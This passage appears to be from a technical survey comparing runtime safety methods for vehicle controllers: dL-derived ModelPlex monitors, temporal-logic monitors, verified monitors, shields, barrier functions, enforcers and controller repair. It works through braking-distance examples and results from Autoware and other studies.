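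They also derive a controller that runs on a clock from one that reacts at exactly the right moment. If a car that must stop before a given point could sense its position continuously, it could accelerate until the remaining distance is v²/(2b). With control cycles of up to T, it has to pass the same stricter test as the train before it accelerates. At 20 metres per second, with Intel's values and a cycle of 1 second, the remaining distance required to accelerate rises from 50 to 90.8 metres. The proof changes one part of the model at a time. It removes the motion beyond the limit, adds a clock, tightens the test and finally replaces the position limit in the evolution domain with a time limit. Only the last step requires reasoning about motion, to show that a car that has passed the tightened test stays within the old position limit for T seconds.

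### The monitor as a judge of test runs

From the two-car model, ModelPlex derives this controller monitor, apart from conditions on the clock and on the signs of the speeds:

```
( y − x ≥ D  ∧  −B ≤ a⁺ ≤ A  ∧  −B ≤ c⁺ ≤ A )
∨ ( y − x ≤ D  ∧  (a⁺ ≤ −b ∨ (v = 0 ∧ a⁺ = 0))
              ∧  (c⁺ ≥ −B ∨ (w = 0 ∧ c⁺ = 0)) )
```

A simulated run fails if this formula is false after any control decision. The program also outputs a number for the violated condition, which the engineer can use to find the corresponding branch of the model.

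Strauss and Mitsch wrote their test scenarios by hand. In one, a rear car with a deliberately simple, faulty controller accelerated as hard as its rules allowed, which quickly took it to the edge of the safe region. It accelerated for one time step too many, the monitor raised an alarm, and the car later ran into the one in front. Braking at the alarm would have prevented the crash.

With the earlier numbers, a single step can determine whether the cars collide. If both cars drive at 20 metres per second and are 60 metres apart, the gap is already below D. If the rear car brakes immediately, it stops at least 35 metres behind the front car, however hard the front car brakes within the assumed limit. If the rear car instead accelerates for one more second while the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs almost 91 metres to stop but has only 85 metres before it reaches the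 front car's stopping point.

A modelling error would show up as a collision with no earlier alarm. The model would have allowed every command that led to the crash, and the sequence of commands would help the modeller find the mistake. Strauss and Mitsch explain this use but don't report finding any modelling errors this way. Their remaining example compares response times of 1 and 6 seconds for two approaching cars, which stop much closer together when the response time is 1 second.

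Strauss and Mitsch report verdicts but no margins, although they mention that the monitors can measure how critical a situation is. A margin could be y − x − D, which is 4.2 metres for a gap of 70 metres in the example. A search program could then vary a scenario to shrink the margin until a test fails. They plan to add such a search, because a hand-written boundary test is unlikely to expose subtler faults.

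### Autoware's path follower and its model

Ishii checked software that people use on real vehicles. Autoware's planner supplies a path as a series of waypoints, and its controller computes steering and acceleration separately. In the configuration that Ishii tested, the steering uses a method called pure pursuit, which picks a point some distance ahead on the path and follows the arc that leads there. If the point is x metres ahead and y metres to the left, the curvature of the arc is

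`k = 2y/(x² + y²)`

A point 10 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left gives a radius of about 50 metres. A standard feedback controller sets the acceleration based on the current speed error and the error accumulated so far.

Ishii wrote two models. One follows Autoware's structure and treats the acceleration function as a black box. It contains sines and cosines, which make proofs difficult. The other slightly changes the waypoint model by Bohrer and colleagues and keeps its tests, Feas and Go, for the curvature and the acceleration.

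A pen-and-paper proof shows that the simpler model can reproduce the run of the more detailed one if the starting condition holds and every command passes Feas and Go. Ishii left these conditions to monitoring. No proof connects Autoware's code or the simulators' physics to the detailed model, but the checks use recorded positions, so they can reveal part of a mismatch.

KeYmaera X proved the same safety and liveness properties for the simpler model as for the original. Safety means that the car stays in its band and arrives only at a permitted speed, and liveness means that it can still reach its waypoint. Ishii had to redo the proofs from scratch because recent versions of KeYmaera X lack some of the commands used in the original proofs.

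### Checks on recorded drives

Ishii wrote the monitors by hand in Python instead of deriving them with ModelPlex, so no proof guarantees that the script matches the formulas. A modified Autoware records the target waypoints, the car's state and the commands, and the script checks these records after the drive. Ishii considers the checks light enough to run while driving but gives no measurement of their overhead.

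The tests covered 163 routes on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, each in two simulators. One is a simple simulator that comes with Autoware, and the other, AWSIM, uses a physics engine. Planning or control failures left 7 routes without logs in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM. The script divided the other drives into overlapping windows, each of which follows the car from one position to its target waypoint at that moment. This gave about 2,700 windows for the simple simulator and 2,000 for AWSIM. The table shows what percentage of them fell into each group:

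| Tolerance for position and speed | Simulator | Starting condition fails | Checks pass, target reached | Some check fails, target reached | Some check fails, target missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m, 0.8 m/s | simple | 9.4 | 83.9 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| 0.2 m, 0.8 m/s | AWSIM | 11.2 | 77.3 | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| 0.05 m, 0.8 m/s | simple | 9.5 | 63.9 | 6.6 | 20.1 |
| 0.05 m, 0.8 m/s | AWSIM | 12.7 | 43.7 | 3.8 | 39.8 |
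| 0.2 m, 0.2 m/s | simple | 9.5 | 70.4 | 3.0 | 17.2 |
| 0.2 m, 0.2 m/s | AWSIM | 11.2 | 66.5 | 2.8 | 19.5 |

Ishii concludes that Autoware reaches its waypoints to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 metres per second. Tighter tolerances made the band condition or the speed condition fail more often. The logs contained accelerations of up to 2.5 metres per second squared in either direction, although the settings limited the controller's output to 1 and the model allowed 1.5.

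No window in any setting passed all the checks but missed its target. Ishii takes this to confirm that the monitoring is sound. The result is unsurprising geometrically, because a car that stays in its band until it draws level with the waypoint passes within ε of it. The script also left out windows whose recordings ended before the car drew level, so a car that stopped short would not have counted as a miss.

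The failed drives may have been among the hardest, because AWSIM runs tended to fail on tight curves. The percentages therefore measure how well Autoware fits the model on the stretches it managed to drive.

### Judging a run and guarding one

When a check runs after the drive, a pass covers only that drive and doesn't limit what the controller will do on the next one. It is still more informative than the absence of a crash. A car that follows 60 metres behind another at 20 metres per second has no accident as long as the front car keeps its speed, but the RSS monitor fails if the rear car doesn't brake. If every decision passes and the motion fits the model, the rear car's safety never depended on the front car not braking hard.

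The two studies also differ in how much of a run they examine. Strauss and Mitsch derived their monitor by proof, but their simulated cars move exactly as the model predicts, so passing the monitor doesn't show how real brakes or tyres would behave. Ishii used a hand-written script, but the positions came from simulators whose physics can differ from the model's.

When the check is used as a guard, a pass means that the command is safe to carry out during the next cycle, provided the physics fits the model. A proved fallback replaces any command that fails, so the guarantee extends to drives that nobody has tested. But the guard has to work with live sensor readings and finish in time.

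RSS already serves as a guard, though not one derived from a dL proof. Intel describes software that limits the accelerations in the driving command when the situation is dangerous. The software checks only the current situation, not the planned command, because the safe distance D already assumes the maximum permitted acceleration during the response time. Mobileye describes the response as braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

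False alarms do little harm in a log, but they interrupt the drive if the check is a guard. At a tolerance of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, some check failed in about 7 percent of Ishii's windows in the simple simulator and 12 percent in AWSIM. Ishii leaves intervention to future work, but Lin and colleagues had already tried it with almost the same waypoint model. Their ModelPlex monitor checked the commands of a neural network in a racing simulator. The network followed its path well on an L-shaped track, but the monitor still raised alarms. Some came when the car had just passed a waypoint and the next one was not yet available, and others when the network corrected large deviations gently. The model also leaves out wheel slip and counter-steering.

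Lin and colleagues concluded that a fallback triggered by this monitor alone would intervene too often, so their design tolerates temporary violations. The fallback acts only if the car could leave the track or hit an obstacle within a short time. With the fallback, the car stayed on the road on two other tracks where it had driven off under the network alone.

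## Comparison with temporal-logic monitors and safety shields

Besides using checks derived from dL proofs, engineers can guard a running machine by monitoring requirements written in temporal logic, a family of logics for statements about time. They can also compute a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions, by solving a game between the controller and its environment.

One example shows the differences. A car drives at 20 metres per second towards a wall 30 metres away. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. Even if it immediately brakes as hard as it can, it will hit the wall at 10 metres per second.

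A temporal-logic monitor for the requirement "the distance always stays positive" finds nothing wrong at this point. The requirement has held so far, and the monitor reports a margin of 30 metres. A controller monitor derived from a dL model would have objected earlier. If the controller acts at least every T = 0.5 seconds and b is the braking rate, the car may hold its speed v only if its distance d from the wall satisfies

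`d > v·T + v²/(2b)`

At 20 metres per second, the right side is 50 metres:

| Distance | Margin for "distance stays positive" | Distance minus stopping distance | Derived check on "hold speed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 60 m | 20 m | passes |
| 50 m | 50 m | 10 m | fails |
| 40 m | 40 m | 0 m | fails |
| 30 m | 30 m | −10 m | fails |

If the fallback brakes at 50 metres, the car stops 10 metres short of the wall. At 30 metres, the derived check can't prevent the crash either. The other monitor's check fails only on impact, which comes 1.5 seconds after the 30-metre point if the car holds its speed.

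The delay comes from checking the safety condition itself, not from using temporal logic. That check comes too late in any notation, as in the water tank example, and an engineer can also write the stopping condition in temporal logic.

### Formulas and margins

Signal temporal logic (STL) makes statements about measured quantities over time. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) gives this grammar:

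`φ ::= μ(x) ≥ c  |  ¬φ  |  φ₁ ∧ φ₂  |  φ₁ U_I φ₂`

Here x stands for the measured values at one moment, μ for any function that turns them into a number, and c for a constant. The last form, "until", is true if φ₂ holds at some time in the interval I and φ₁ holds up to then. Two common abbreviations are F_I φ, which means that φ holds at some time in I, and G_I φ, which means that φ holds throughout I.

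A monitor can return true or false, or it can return a robustness value, a number that also measures how clearly the formula holds or fails. According to *RTAMT* (2025), which describes a library of such monitors for robotics, Fainekos and Pappas first proposed giving temporal logic values of this kind. The most common version follows these rules:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| μ(x) ≥ c | μ(x) − c |
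| ¬φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | the smaller of the two values |
| F_I φ | the largest value of φ in I |
| G_I φ | the smallest value of φ in I |

According to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), a formula holds if its robustness value is positive and fails if it is negative, while a value of zero is inconclusive.

The car's 30-metre margin is therefore correct, but it applies only to the recording, not to what might happen next. Any other recording whose distances differ by less than 30 metres would also satisfy the requirement. This is useful to know if the distance sensor is inaccurate, but it doesn't help determine whether the brakes are strong enough.

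Robustness values are also hard to interpret when a formula mixes units. For the formula "the distance is positive and the speed is below 25", a distance of 30 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second give margins of 30 metres and 5 metres per second, and the monitor returns the smaller number, 5. An engineer has to scale the quantities first for the result to be meaningful.

Because μ can be any function, the stopping condition fits into a single atom:

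`G( d − v²/(2b) ≥ 0 )`

Its robustness in the scene is −10 metres. The engineer can also add the term v·T, which gives the same warning at 50 metres as the derived check. The two monitors then evaluate the same arithmetic but differ in the origin of the condition and the proof behind it.

The condition derived in dL comes with a safety theorem about the modelled car, whereas a temporal-logic monitor evaluates whatever formula the engineer wrote. Suppose the engineer enters a braking rate of 8 instead of 5. The calculated stopping distance is then 25 metres, and the monitor reports a margin of 5 metres even though the car is already certain to crash. A dL proof about a car that brakes at 5 would fail with this condition. If the model contained the wrong rate, the proof would succeed, and only a model monitor could detect the mistake.

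Some temporal-logic monitors use a model to predict violations, such as the one in *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (2025). With an accurate model of the brakes, such a monitor could in principle detect from the plain requirement "distance stays positive" that a crash has become unavoidable.

### History and deadlines

A formula has a definite value on a finished recording, but during a drive the rest of the signal is still unknown. Suppose a requirement's robustness is the smallest distance measured over one minute, and the smallest in the first 20 seconds was 30 metres. The final robustness can no longer exceed 30 metres, but it may still fall to any lower value. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) defines values for such partial recordings and gives an algorithm that updates them as data arrive. In its two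 case studies, one from the car industry and one from an online course, monitoring saved far more computation on demanding simulations than it used.

Temporal logic is best suited to requirements that relate events far apart in time. A monitor formula derived by ModelPlex compares only two successive states. To check that a car brakes within 2 seconds of a warning, an engineer would have to add a timer to the dL model for each warning that may be pending at the same time, and the safety proof would have to account for all of these timers.

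Schneider, Basin and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, remark that dL "cannot easily express metric temporal properties", meaning properties with time limits. Their own logic handles them in one line:

`A(x) → F_[1,2] ∃y B(x, y)`

The formula requires every event A to have a matching event B one or two time units later. If A(x) is a warning about obstacle x and B(x, y) is a response y to that obstacle, the formula covers any number of obstacles. In one example, two A events arrive at time 1. The match for the first comes at time 2, but the match for the second comes at time 5, which is too late.

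The monitor reports the violation at time 5, although the deadline passed at time 3. It tracks time only through the time stamps on incoming events, so it can't detect a missed deadline until the next event arrives. If a fallback depends on the verdict, the engineer has to send the monitor regular time signals.

The "until" operator would also suit Ishii's check that Autoware's car stays in its band until it draws level with the waypoint.

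### What a verified monitor guarantees

The algorithms behind such monitors are complicated, and several groups have proved theirs correct. Schneider and colleagues verified their monitor, VeriMon, in Isabelle/HOL with about 3,000 lines of definitions and proofs. They proved that every violation VeriMon reports is a violation under the formal definition of the logic, and that VeriMon eventually reports every violation that the events establish.

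The theorem applies to a large class of formulas. It requires future deadlines to be finite, because otherwise the monitor might wait forever. It also excludes a formula such as ¬A(x) when it stands alone, because infinitely many values of x satisfy it.

Isabelle/HOL generates about 2,800 lines of VeriMon's code from the proved algorithm. The code that reads formulas and event logs comes from MonPoly, an older unverified monitor, and another 130 lines of unverified code connect the parts. The original version of VeriMon processed about 4,000 events per second on a demanding formula, compared with 23,000 for MonPoly. Schneider and colleagues also tested it against MonPoly and another monitor, DejaVu, on random inputs, and found cases where each of those two deviated from the standard meaning of the formulas. *VeriMon*, by Basin, Dardinier and colleagues, describes how the tool has developed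 since.

VeriMon's verdicts are true or false. *A Verified Online Monitor for Metric Temporal Logic with Quantitative Semantics* (Chattopadhyay and Mamouras, 2020) presents a monitor that computes robustness values and proves it correct in Coq. Its formulas refer only to the past, so every reading immediately yields a value, such as the smallest distance in the last ten readings. A translation turns each operator into a small machine that takes one reading at a time, and connects these machines as the formula connects its parts.

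Rounding affects such a monitor less than it affects a long arithmetic formula, because taking the minimum or maximum of two numbers selects one of them and adds no error. Evaluating an atom such as d − v²/(2b) can still introduce rounding error, which the proof does not cover because it takes the atomic functions as given.

None of these theorems concerns the physical system. A verified monitor for "the distance always stays positive" can correctly find the distance positive, at 30 metres, 1.5 seconds before the crash. *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, by Baumeister, Dauer and colleagues, addresses part of this problem for Lola, a language for writing monitors. Its extension to Lola verifies that a monitor's specification meets the assumptions and assertions engineers have added to it. VeriPhy proves both that passing the check implies safety in the model and that the machine code implements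 the check correctly, but only for requirements that can be stated well in dL.

### Shields from a finite game

A monitor checks a condition that someone has supplied, whereas a shield is computed. Bloem and colleagues presented the method for computing shields in *Shield Synthesis* (2015), and Alshiekh and colleagues used it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018) to keep learning programs safe during and after training.

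The engineer describes the system as a game with a finite number of states and actions. In each turn the controller picks an action, and the environment then picks one of the states to which that action can lead. A program computes the safe actions backwards:

1. Mark every state that violates the requirement as lost.
2. In each other state, strike out every action that could lead to a lost state.
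3. Mark each state that has no actions left as lost.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The procedure ends because it can remove each action only once. The remaining actions form the shield. It is as permissive as possible, since every action it blocks would have let the environment force a violation.

The engineer can model the car as such a game by dividing the distance to the wall into cells. The speed is 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 metres per second, and each turn lasts 1 second, so that full braking lowers the speed by one step. Braking from 20 metres per second, the car covers 17.5 metres in the first turn, then 12.5, 7.5 and 2.5, so it needs 40 metres to stop.

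With cells 10 metres long, the game no longer contains the exact position. A car somewhere between 50 and 60 metres from the wall will be between 32.5 and 42.5 metres away after the first second, which touches two cells. To be safe, the program has to assume the nearer one, and the same loss of precision occurs in each of the following seconds. After four rounds nothing changes any more, and the shield requires these distances:

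| Speed | Exact stopping distance | With 10 m cells | With 1 m cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 10 m | 3 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 20 m | 11 m |
| 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 40 m | 24 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 60 m | 42 m |

The coarse shield is safe, but at top speed it requires 20 metres more than necessary. A careless division into cells can also make a shield unsafe. Suppose the program represents each cell by its midpoint. For a car travelling at 15 metres per second in the cell from 20 to 30 metres, it uses a distance of 25 metres and calculates that the car can stop in time. But the car may be only 21 metres away, and it needs 22.5 metres to stop.

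Smaller cells reduce the error but require more computation. At 100 cells per variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 states, one with four has 100 million, and one with six has a trillion. The formula v²/(2b) is exact and covers every speed and braking rate without dividing them into cells, while a shield computed for one braking rate has to be recomputed for another. Adaptive shielding relies on the formula's generality for the train.

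CESAR solves a similar game with formulas over the real numbers, so the differential equations must be manageable. The finite game requires only a bound on where each action leads, and it also suits systems that are already discrete, such as a program that moves a piece on a game board.

### Shields that limit acceleration and jerk

Ordinary shields treat each state as either safe or unsafe, so the engineer has to include speed in the state by hand. If the state contained only position, a shield could not distinguish a parked car 30 metres from a wall from a speeding car at the same distance. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) compute speed and its successive rates of change from the last few positions. Positions 50 and 30 metres from the wall, measured one second apart, give a speed of 20 metres per second. Three positions give the acceleration, and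 four give the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

A requirement that limits the k-th rate of change involves k + 1 successive positions. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield needs to store only the last k, because the candidate next position is the remaining one. They also prove that storing fewer is not enough in general.

The number of possible histories grows quickly, so their fastest method works level by level. It first finds the positions from which the car can avoid the wall, then considers speeds only for those positions, then accelerations only for the remaining combinations. They tested it on a car in a two-dimensional grid, using a laptop and a 60-second time limit. For a grid of about 65,000 positions with limits on four rates of change, the level-by-level method took 24 seconds and the other two methods timed out. When the car could move further in each step and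 the first three limits were looser or unchanged, the early levels ruled out nothing and all three methods timed out.

The guarantee holds on the grid. Cano and colleagues leave the shield's effect on the underlying continuous motion to future work, so extending the guarantee to a real car would still require an argument like the one about cells and midpoints.

### Barrier functions and their runtime verification

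Control engineers often use control barrier functions, which assign a number B to every state. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) lists three conditions. B must be at least 0 in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. Wherever B is at least 0, the motion must also satisfy B′ + α(B) ≥ 0, where B′ is the rate at which B changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The rate at which B may fall therefore shrinks to zero as B nears zero, and the system never leaves the region where B ≥ 0. For the car, B can be d − v²/(2b). If the car brakes at a rate u, B changes at the rate v·(u/b − 1). With α(B) equal to B per second, a car at 20 metres per second may hold its speed at 60 metres from the wall, must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more at 50 metres, and must brake fully at 40. The required braking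 increases gradually, whereas a fallback usually brakes as hard as it can. A barrier function serves much the same purpose as a loop invariant and also needs a proof. Its third condition must hold at every instant, so a controller that acts only every half second needs an extra margin.

Researchers also train neural networks to serve as barrier functions, often together with the controller. Someone must then verify that the network meets the three conditions, which can take a very long time. Henzinger and colleagues report verification times for a system with six state variables in which one satellite approaches another. An existing verifier needed 50 seconds for a network with two layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. It had not finished after two hours for a network with eight layers of 16 neurons.

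One proposed method verifies only the part of the state space that the satellite is about to enter. At each step, a program computes a region that encloses all states the satellite could reach within a lookahead period. If this region includes an unsafe state, the program checks the barrier conditions on the part of the boundary B = 0 inside the region. The program needs limits on the commands the controller can give, but not access to the controller itself.

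The lookahead must be long enough for a fallback to work, so the car in the scene would need at least the 4 seconds it takes to stop. The theorem adds two observation periods to this minimum and requires each verification to finish within one period, so that the alarm comes in time to act. For the satellite, which acts every 0.1 seconds, the check took less than 16 milliseconds on average, even with a lookahead of 20 seconds.

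For the network on which the static verifier was inconclusive, the program found a violated condition in 5 of 323 runs with a lookahead of 4 seconds, and in 164 with a lookahead of 20 seconds. These alarms mean that the barrier function is wrong at some state the satellite could reach, but the satellite would not necessarily have gone there. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a fallback may still come too late if the system is already close to leaving the safe region. The program also relies on a model to predict the motion and, unlike a model monitor, does not compare that model with the observed motion.

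### Correcting commands between readings

A derived controller monitor can intervene only when the controller acts, so it reserves enough distance for a whole control cycle. The enforcer in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) can also intervene between those actions. The engineer describes the permitted behaviour as a hybrid automaton, a diagram of operating modes, each with its own differential equations and conditions. The enforcer can suppress a command, delay it, or insert one of its own.

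The enforcer was tested on a cruise control that receives a command every second and must stay more than 10 metres behind a car travelling at a constant 50 kilometres per hour. The simulated controller was faulty and kept accelerating. Its first command came when the gap was slightly below the 100 metres required for acceleration, so the enforcer delayed it by 0.29 seconds. At 5.22 seconds the gap fell below 100 metres again, and the enforcer inserted a command to hold the speed without waiting for the next scheduled command. Later it suppressed another acceleration and inserted a deceleration. The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds per event on average.

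The conditions in the automaton come from a braking curve that Sarwar and colleagues computed separately:

`v_safe = √(w² + 2K(d − D))`

Here w is the speed of the car in front, K the braking rate and D the distance to keep. For the wall, w and D are 0, and the curve is the stopping condition solved for speed. With K = 5, it allows 17.3 metres per second at 30 metres, so the car's speed of 20 metres per second would exceed it.

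The correctness result assumes that the requirement is enforceable, meaning that from every permitted state, some action leads to another permitted state. This condition is weak as stated, because "carry on as before" counts as an action and takes no time. With the requirement d > 0, a car 30 metres from the wall meets the condition but still crashes. The protection therefore depends on the braking curve, and no proof connects that curve to the automaton's differential equations, as a dL proof would have to.

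The method also applies only to classes of hybrid automata for which a program can always compute the reachable states. Sarwar and colleagues leave more general nonlinear motion and sensor noise to future work. Between readings, the enforcer relies entirely on its model, so it would not detect the car in front braking.

### Repairing the controller

Prebet and colleagues tried to verify a neural network but instead obtained lists of states in which it acts unsafely. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use such failed verifications to correct the controller itself. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and assign one action to each.

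ReachECO steps backwards from a violation, one control cycle at a time, until it finds a point where a different action leads to a safe continuation. Blocking only the last action before the violation is not enough. In the scene, no action at 30 metres prevents the crash, so with half-second cycles ReachECO would go back to 50 metres and replace "hold speed" with braking. Corrections for different violations may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver searches for one controller that satisfies them all and stays close to the original.

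If ReachECO returns a controller, a theorem guarantees that the controller is safe from all the given starting states, either for a stated number of steps or forever. The guarantee assumes that the program's estimates of the motion cover everything that could happen. These estimates can also include motion that could not happen, so ReachECO may repair behaviour that was harmless. One simulated car had no violations in 1,000 test runs but failed verification, and ReachECO changed its action in 39 cells to make the proof succeed.

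The experiments include the cruise control task that Fulton and Platzer introduced. Here ReachECO's speed depended heavily on what it knew in advance about states from which a collision is unavoidable. These are mean times for verifying and repairing five controllers, with gaps of up to 30 at the start:

| Information about unavoidable collisions | Time |
|---|---|
| none, and none collected along the way | 163 s |
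| collected during the repair | 29 s |
| computed roughly in advance | 11 s |
| exact boundary | 3 s |

The exact boundary is a braking condition of the same type as the loop invariant in the dL proof, so a numerical method that starts from a proved formula can skip most of its search. For gaps of up to 100, ReachECO repaired all five controllers in about 19 seconds without being given the boundary, provided it considered only full braking as a correction. Most of its changes were close to the boundary anyway.

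A repaired controller still depends on the model, as does any network verified in advance. Kresse and colleagues name systems with more variables as the most important remaining challenge.

### Choosing an approach

The approaches can work side by side. A car could use a derived check for its braking distance and a temporal-logic monitor for the time within which a driver has to respond to a warning. The enforcer by Sarwar and colleagues suits controllers that issue discrete commands and allow correction between them. Repair suits small learned controllers on hardware that has no time or no fallback for a check. For the other four approaches, this table compares typical uses:

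| | Check derived from a dL proof | Temporal-logic monitor | Finite-game shield | Control barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the condition | prover derives it from a proved model | engineer writes it | program computes it from a finite model | engineer designs it or a network learns it |
| Dynamics | differential equations with discrete control | none needed, works on recorded signals | finite steps; continuous motion only through cells | differential equations, mostly without discrete modes |
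| What is proved | accepted commands keep the model safe | for verified monitors, that verdicts match the formula | accepted actions keep the game safe | the system stays where B ≥ 0, if the conditions hold |
| Model error | model monitor detects it; proofs can include stated bounds | no model to be wrong, but no warning of deviations either | covered only if the game includes it | covered only if the conditions include it |
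| Runtime cost | plain arithmetic, 28 nanoseconds for the robot's distance check | grows with formula and history; about 0.25 milliseconds per event for the first VeriMon | a table lookup, but the table can be very large | one inequality, often a small optimisation problem |
| Human effort | model, invariant and sometimes days of proof | writing the right formula | finite model and a sound choice of cells | finding B and proving its conditions |
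| Suits best | braking, filling and steering with known physics and few variables | deadlines, sequences of events, analysis of logs | discrete tasks and small systems without usable equations | smooth, frequent corrections to continuous commands |
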